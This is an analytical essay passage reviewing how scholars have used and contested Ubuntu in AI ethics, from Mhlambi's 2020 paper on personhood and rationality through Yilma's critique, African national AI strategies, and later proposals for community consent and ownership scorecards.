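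The verdict on Adam is troubling because, although he was merciless, he told the truth about a crime. A test that rewards loyalty to those nearby could count against any whistleblower. Jecker and colleagues do deny personhood to a robot that helps its companions commit terrible crimes, so fitting in is not enough for them. They say less about how a good member of a community should oppose the others.

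Jecker and colleagues' neglect of inner experience also matters more now than it did when they published the paper in April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. They noted that the robots of the time were not like Klara, but companies now sell chatbots that can sound patient and caring for hours. If personhood depends on caring behaviour, a firm could bring its product closer to personhood by making it more charming, even if it aims to keep customers paying. Jecker and colleagues recognise the danger of designing robots for profit, but their criteria make it difficult to tell a kind machine from one that acts kind to sell.

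Van Norren rejects machine personhood because a machine lacks *ntu*, the life force that she thinks connects all living things. She adds that a person also has feeling, intuition and the capacity to grow morally. She is answering the philosopher C. S. Wareham, and quotes his argument that AI systems could be "both subjects and objects of relationships of identity and solidarity", the two parts of community in Metz's theory. He returned to the question in a later book chapter, Wareham (2023). Someone who does not believe in a life force can set aside that part of Van Norren's argument, but would still have to explain how a machine that feels nothing could care about anyone for their own sake.

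In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, Naidoo (2026) reaches the same conclusion by considering how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. Naidoo argues that these systems simulate human social life without sharing in it. People may grow used to one-sided conversations in which the other party is never vulnerable and never has to answer for anything. Designers can build software that supports communities, but Naidoo thinks that anyone who treats the software itself as having ubuntu misunderstands what persons are.

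Naidoo also warns of a "relational apartheid", in which poorer people increasingly deal with machines while richer people can still reach a human being. A shorter piece for ITWeb says, "Some people still get people. Others get systems." The refused applicants in Riverside would experience this divide if a chatbot handled their complaints while Hilltop's customers could call a branch manager.

This objection does not depend on whether machines could ever be persons, and it is closer to Mhlambi's concern with inequality than the debate about Klara. But the ITWeb piece accepts that automation sometimes improves access. For a patient who lives hours from the nearest nurse, a chatbot may be the only source of advice at night. The chatbot helps that patient unless the health department uses it as a reason not to hire a nurse.

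## How scholars of decolonial and African AI have used and disputed the paper

After 2020, Mhlambi wrote and spoke less about what makes someone a person and more about who owns AI and who pays for it. Other scholars still cite the paper, often in a single sentence. Two critics have asked whether Ubuntu can do what its supporters in AI ethics expect of it.

### From personhood to ownership

By March 2022, Mhlambi and other scholars had drafted the Decolonial AI Manyfesto. Decolonial AI is scholarship and activism that traces AI's harms to colonial structures and seeks to shift control to the communities affected. According to Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), an interview with Mhlambi, the drafters wanted historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". The spelling "Manyfesto" fits their idea that many worlds can exist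 within one. The statement leaves room for people who would start from a tradition other than ubuntu, the single framework Mhlambi had offered in 2020.

Mhlambi connected this pluralism with Ubuntu in a talk at Stanford in early 2022. Wright (2022), in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, quotes him as saying "my worldview is always incomplete", which was his reason for saying that designers need to consult the people they design for. He saw no need for one universal system, though he worried that a movement with so many viewpoints might lose its core meaning. Pluralism also has a practical limit, because when two communities with different views of blasphemy share a social network, someone has to decide whether a post stays up.

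Mhlambi's most urgent point in the talk was that large technology companies now keep African countries from economic independence, a situation he calls corporate neocolonialism. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, described a similar position when he wrote that his country had won political but not economic independence, and Joshua Nkomo said much the same of Zimbabwe. Speaking of South Africa, Mhlambi said that any human rights framework is incomplete without economic freedom. That standard also applies to his own 2020 framework, which included funding for technical training but no plan for economic independence.

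In the interview, Mhlambi rejected the common view that better data will fix AI's harms, arguing that even a very precise dataset describes society as it is, biases included. He also argued that if most of the engineers trained in the West and most of the investors work in Silicon Valley, these two groups decide which problems AI will address before anyone collects data, and nobody asks the people elsewhere who will live with the results.

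Mhlambi went too far in saying that more data "doesn't solve anything". Missing data causes some harms, as when a phone can't predict words in isiNdebele, and his own keyboard, Bhala, was an attempt to fix that problem. But his point about investors holds even for a keyboard, because someone still has to think that isiNdebele speakers are worth the expense.

In the interview, Mhlambi also changes the history he told in 2020. He still connects AI with rationality, and compares people's trust in its answers to the ancient Greeks' trust in oracles. But he now says that colonisation "was never about race or domination per se", but about capitalism, and that racism arose to justify greed. Religion and later rationality served as justifications too. This order of events fits the early start of the slave trade better and makes the idea of the rational individual less fundamental. If profit came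 first, a better account of personhood won't be enough to end the exploitation, so it makes sense that he turned to ownership.

Mhlambi argues that methods of control spread from colonies to everyone else, and gives the example of fingerprinting, which he says originated in South Africa and eventually led to eugenics. This history needs correcting, because British officials in India used fingerprints earlier, and Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" before he published his book on fingerprints. South Africa did use fingerprints early on to control Black and Indian people, so the example still supports his broader point.

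### Relational autonomy

In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue that many AI ethics frameworks treat autonomy as rational self-determination and so miss many of the ways AI can violate it, including harms tied to colonisation. They propose rethinking the principle of autonomy using relational theories, which hold that people's relationships and social conditions help determine whether they can govern their own lives.

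Readers can check this claim more easily than the history in the 2020 paper, because the frameworks are public documents. Tiribelli's own article from the same year, *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*, draws on a review of more than 80 frameworks. They describe autonomy in terms such as self-determination, control over one's information and the freedom to withdraw consent.

Suppose a woman never applies for a loan because she has watched banks turn down everyone on her street. On the usual account, her autonomy is intact because nobody has deceived or forced her and she has reasoned well from what she knows. Tiribelli would disagree, because oppression has already shaped the options she chooses from. This view improves on asking only whether someone consented, but its well-known danger is that an official who thinks oppression has distorted a woman's choices may feel entitled to overrule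 them.

Tiribelli applies the idea to design by criticising methods that make a system perform equally well for every group, which she thinks fix bias only superficially and leave the underlying inequality in place. Her example is an American hospital system that used past medical spending to decide which patients most needed extra care. Less had typically been spent on Black patients, so the system underestimated their need. Tiribelli wants designers to find out why less was spent and to use AI to reveal such patterns. Her criticism of statistical methods is somewhat too harsh, though, because researchers discovered this bias by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

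Tiribelli draws on Ubuntu and on Western feminists, who had been writing about relational autonomy for decades. This makes Tiribelli's argument persuasive to people who know nothing about Ubuntu. It also means the argument no longer depends on Ubuntu, as Mhlambi's 2020 paper did.

The same is true of her more recent work. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, Tiribelli (2026) compares Ubuntu with the ethics of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, and of the Māori of New Zealand. She asks what personhood and a flourishing identity mean in each, and finds that mainstream AI ethics largely lacks the relational values central to these traditions. She keeps Western ethics alongside them by adopting "Two-Eyed Seeing", an approach from the Mi'kmaq of eastern Canada in which people learn to see with the strengths of Indigenous knowledge through one eye and those of Western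 knowledge through the other.

This work extends Mhlambi's original subject, personhood, well beyond southern Africa. The similar values found on three continents suggest a wider gap in the usual frameworks than one tradition could reveal. The approach is less helpful when the two perspectives conflict, for example when a community wants to keep its ancestral knowledge out of a training dataset and a researcher believes that knowledge should be open to all.

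### What other scholars cite the paper for

Many references to the 2020 paper are brief. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *The Ubuntu Robot*, mentions Mhlambi once, as someone who has proposed Ubuntu for a more relational approach to governing AI. Coeckelbergh draws his own argument chiefly from the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from how people use them, and Coeckelbergh thinks robots get theirs the same way. He thinks a machine built to keep one lonely person company could become an "Ubuntu robot", with little change to its hardware, if a community gave it a role and set its goals together. He suspects the West needs such a robot more than Africa does.

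Gwagwa and colleagues rely on Mhlambi more. They cite him for the claim that AI rests on a Western conception of rationality that excludes people who don't meet its standard, and again when they call Ubuntu one of Africa's greatest gifts to the world. However, they present the first claim as support for Metz's criticism of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results. Metz objects that utilitarianism recommends some immoral acts, which is a different complaint from Mhlambi's. Their proposal is also milder than Mhlambi's. They want Ubuntu to help put existing principles such as justice and solidarity into practice, which doesn't require his history of personhood.

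By 2026 the paper had become a standard reference. *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026), a framework for African schools, credits Mhlambi in half a sentence with having reframed "rationality as relationality". A citation this brief shows that people know the paper, but not that its reasoning has persuaded them. Apart from Tiribelli's, the most thorough test of the hopes behind the paper comes from a critic.

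### Yilma's three questions

Supporters of Ubuntu often say that AI ethics commits an epistemic injustice against Africans. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced this term for a wrong done to people as knowers, such as discounting what they say because of who they are. Yilma (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, applies the term to the neglect of African values in AI in *Ethics of AI in Africa* and asks whether Ubuntu can remedy this injustice. Yilma asks three questions about Ubuntu and answers no to all of them.

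The first question is whether Ubuntu has a clear set of principles. Gwagwa and colleagues list solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, which Yilma finds too general and not distinctively African. In a 2021 resolution on AI, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate values, although Ubuntu is communitarian. The Commission also listed freedom from domination and discrimination, which human rights law already protects everywhere.

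Yilma is right about the lists, but "fairness" and "autonomy" are vague too. Lawyers and philosophers made those words usable by arguing over cases for generations. Ubuntu has had much less of this work in AI, which is a reason to do more of it.

Yilma also asks whether Ubuntu is clear enough to guide the people who build and govern AI. A programmer who reads that a person is a person through others has no obvious way to apply it. Yilma adds that the word's meaning is unsettled and that city life has weakened the village communities where people practised Ubuntu.

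Yilma also says that nobody has explored what the saying would mean for the design of technology. That overlooks Mhlambi's eight proposals, such as user control over recommendations. Yilma cites the pages where they appear, but only for the general idea that Ubuntu complements rationalism. The proposals don't fully answer the objection, since most of them concern governance rather than design. Coeckelbergh thinks Ubuntu depends less on a machine's code than on how people use the machine, so he might add that Yilma looks for Ubuntu in the wrong place.

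Finally, Yilma questions whether Ubuntu represents Africa's fifty-five culturally diverse countries. Metz's definition of African ethics leaves out the Arab north, and Yilma cites page 12 of Mhlambi's paper as conceding that Ubuntu is prominent only in the south. Yilma doubts its prominence even there. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned Ubuntu, but the current one does not, and migrants from other African countries have suffered xenophobic attacks there. Yilma also cites Gade's finding that Ubuntu played no significant part in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, one of Mhlambi's examples.

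Some of this evidence is weak. South Africa's Constitutional Court appealed to Ubuntu in 1995 when it abolished the death penalty, so the idea has mattered in law. People can also hold a value that their neighbours violate, as happens with human rights. The objection is strong against anyone who presents Ubuntu as the ethics of a whole continent, but weak against Mhlambi's framework, which could be sound even if only southern Africans had thought of it.

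### Ubuntu in African AI policy

Yilma then looks for Ubuntu in five national AI strategies, the only ones that African governments had published in English at the time.

| Country | Year | Approach to ethics | Ubuntu, on Yilma's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2018 | Calls for a code of ethics without drafting one | Absent |
| Egypt | 2019, charter added 2023 | Five principles common in Western guidelines | Absent |
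| Ghana | 2022 | Plans to circulate international guidelines | Absent |
| Benin | 2023 | Human rights and a list of values | Indirect |
| Rwanda | 2023 | Promises practical guidelines | Absent |

Benin's strategy does not use the word "Ubuntu", but Yilma sees the idea in its call for AI systems that take account of "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and, later in the list, solidarity. The drafters may well have borrowed the first four from the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, where they are the first four of five headings, in the same order. That explanation is simpler, and if it is right, none of the five strategies clearly reflects Ubuntu.

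But the sample is a poor place to look for Ubuntu. Egypt and Mauritius are unlikely candidates, and none of the five countries is on the southern African mainland, where the idea is strongest. South Africa's national policy would be a better test, but Yilma's survey doesn't include it. The nearest substitute is a 2021 blueprint for African governments, which South Africa led the drafting of, and Yilma found no trace of Ubuntu there either. Yilma suggests this is partly because ministries responsible for digital affairs led most of the drafting and may have had few ethicists to help.

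Continental bodies have been more willing to use the word "Ubuntu". The African Commission named it in its 2021 resolution and again in a draft study on AI published in April 2025. The African Union, in its continental strategy adopted in July 2024, asks that future ethics guidelines respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". Yilma's claim in the abstract that African AI initiatives rarely refer to Ubuntu is fair. In the conclusion, however, Yilma writes that only Benin's strategy refers to it, which contradicts Yilma's own quotation from the African Union.

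Yilma thinks the African Union promised little, because to "respect" a value may mean only to avoid damaging it. Human rights lawyers sometimes use the word in this limited sense, though the drafters may not have chosen it so carefully. Their description of Ubuntu is a bigger problem, because it puts the community *over* the individual and so invites the conflict with individual rights that Mhlambi's framework has to avoid.

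UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which forty-six African states endorsed, includes the idea of Ubuntu without naming it. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who helped draft the text, has explained that the group added its section on living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies to incorporate Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. Because the section is general enough to cover all three, a government can learn little about any of them from it.

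### From invoking Ubuntu to using it

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, criticizes a pattern in the literature in a July 2025 essay, republished by the university as *Beyond a buzzword* (2025). Scholars list AI's harms, introduce Ubuntu as the alternative to individualism, and praise care and solidarity, but leave the analysis of the harms unchanged. In the abstract for an October 2025 seminar, *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, Nyamnjoh warns of tokenism and argues for using Ubuntu to shift power.

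Yilma wants Ubuntu defined more clearly. For Nyamnjoh, a clear definition would not be enough, because Ubuntu should change what people conclude. A ministry, for example, could adopt a precise list of Ubuntu values and still buy the same software on the same terms.

Nyamnjoh allows some exceptions, including work on privacy that rejects individual consent as a sufficient basis for collecting data. Some scholars instead propose a data commons, a shared resource that people govern together. Mhlambi's plan for communities to license their data fits this exception, although Nyamnjoh does not mention him in the essay.

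The other exceptions are in work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe. They use African feminism to criticise patriarchal versions of Ubuntu, and point out that mining and electronic waste often harm women who farm and care for others. They also object to companies that put polluting AI infrastructure in Africa because regulation is weak there. They call this a breach of the obligations that people have to one another, to their ancestors and to future generations, whereas most critics would call it a failure of regulation or consent. Even in this work, Nyamnjoh finds little about which institutions or rules would have to change.

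Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, try to supply such detail. They think most frameworks treat trust as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. They themselves see it as a moral relationship that developers have to maintain with a community over time. They take four principles from Ubuntu and related ideas: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", which means explaining openly why a system works as it does and what values went into it.

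They apply these at each stage of development, using the example of software that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers first agree on the system's purpose. Communities and clinicians help decide which data it needs, such as local patterns of drug resistance, and patients can control how others reuse their records. The same groups then define success, perhaps as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without delays in treatment. After release, a committee representing everyone involved reviews the system, and developers can restore an earlier version if an update makes it worse.

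This largely answers Yilma's second question, because a developer could start work on it now. It answers Nyamnjoh less fully, because workshops with users are ordinary good practice in software design and the idea of design publicity comes from earlier work on algorithmic transparency. The antibiotic case is also an illustration rather than a trial, so it can't show that patients would trust the software more.

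*Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* (Primus, 2026) is closer to Mhlambi's later concern with ownership. Mpho Primus, a computational linguist at the University of Johannesburg, describes a forthcoming scorecard for judging AI partnerships on ownership, skills, data sovereignty, governance and social and economic benefit. For example, a health ministry might have to choose between a cheap clinic chatbot whose foreign supplier keeps the data and the expertise, and a more expensive one whose supplier trains local engineers to run it. The ministry would probably take the first if it looked only at price and accuracy, but the scorecard could favour the second.

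So the scorecard could change a decision, as Nyamnjoh asks. It is less clear that Ubuntu would be responsible, because a minister who cared only about local industry might choose the same supplier for the same reasons.

Ubuntu makes a more distinctive contribution to a proposal that Amugongo and colleagues make almost in passing. They want communities to give collective informed consent to an AI system, in addition to each individual's consent. Consent means little without the power to refuse, so a community would have to be able to stop the antibiotic software even if the regulator had approved it and many patients wanted it. Few existing rules give communities this power, and creating it would raise the question of who may speak for a community, as Mhlambi's licensing plan does.
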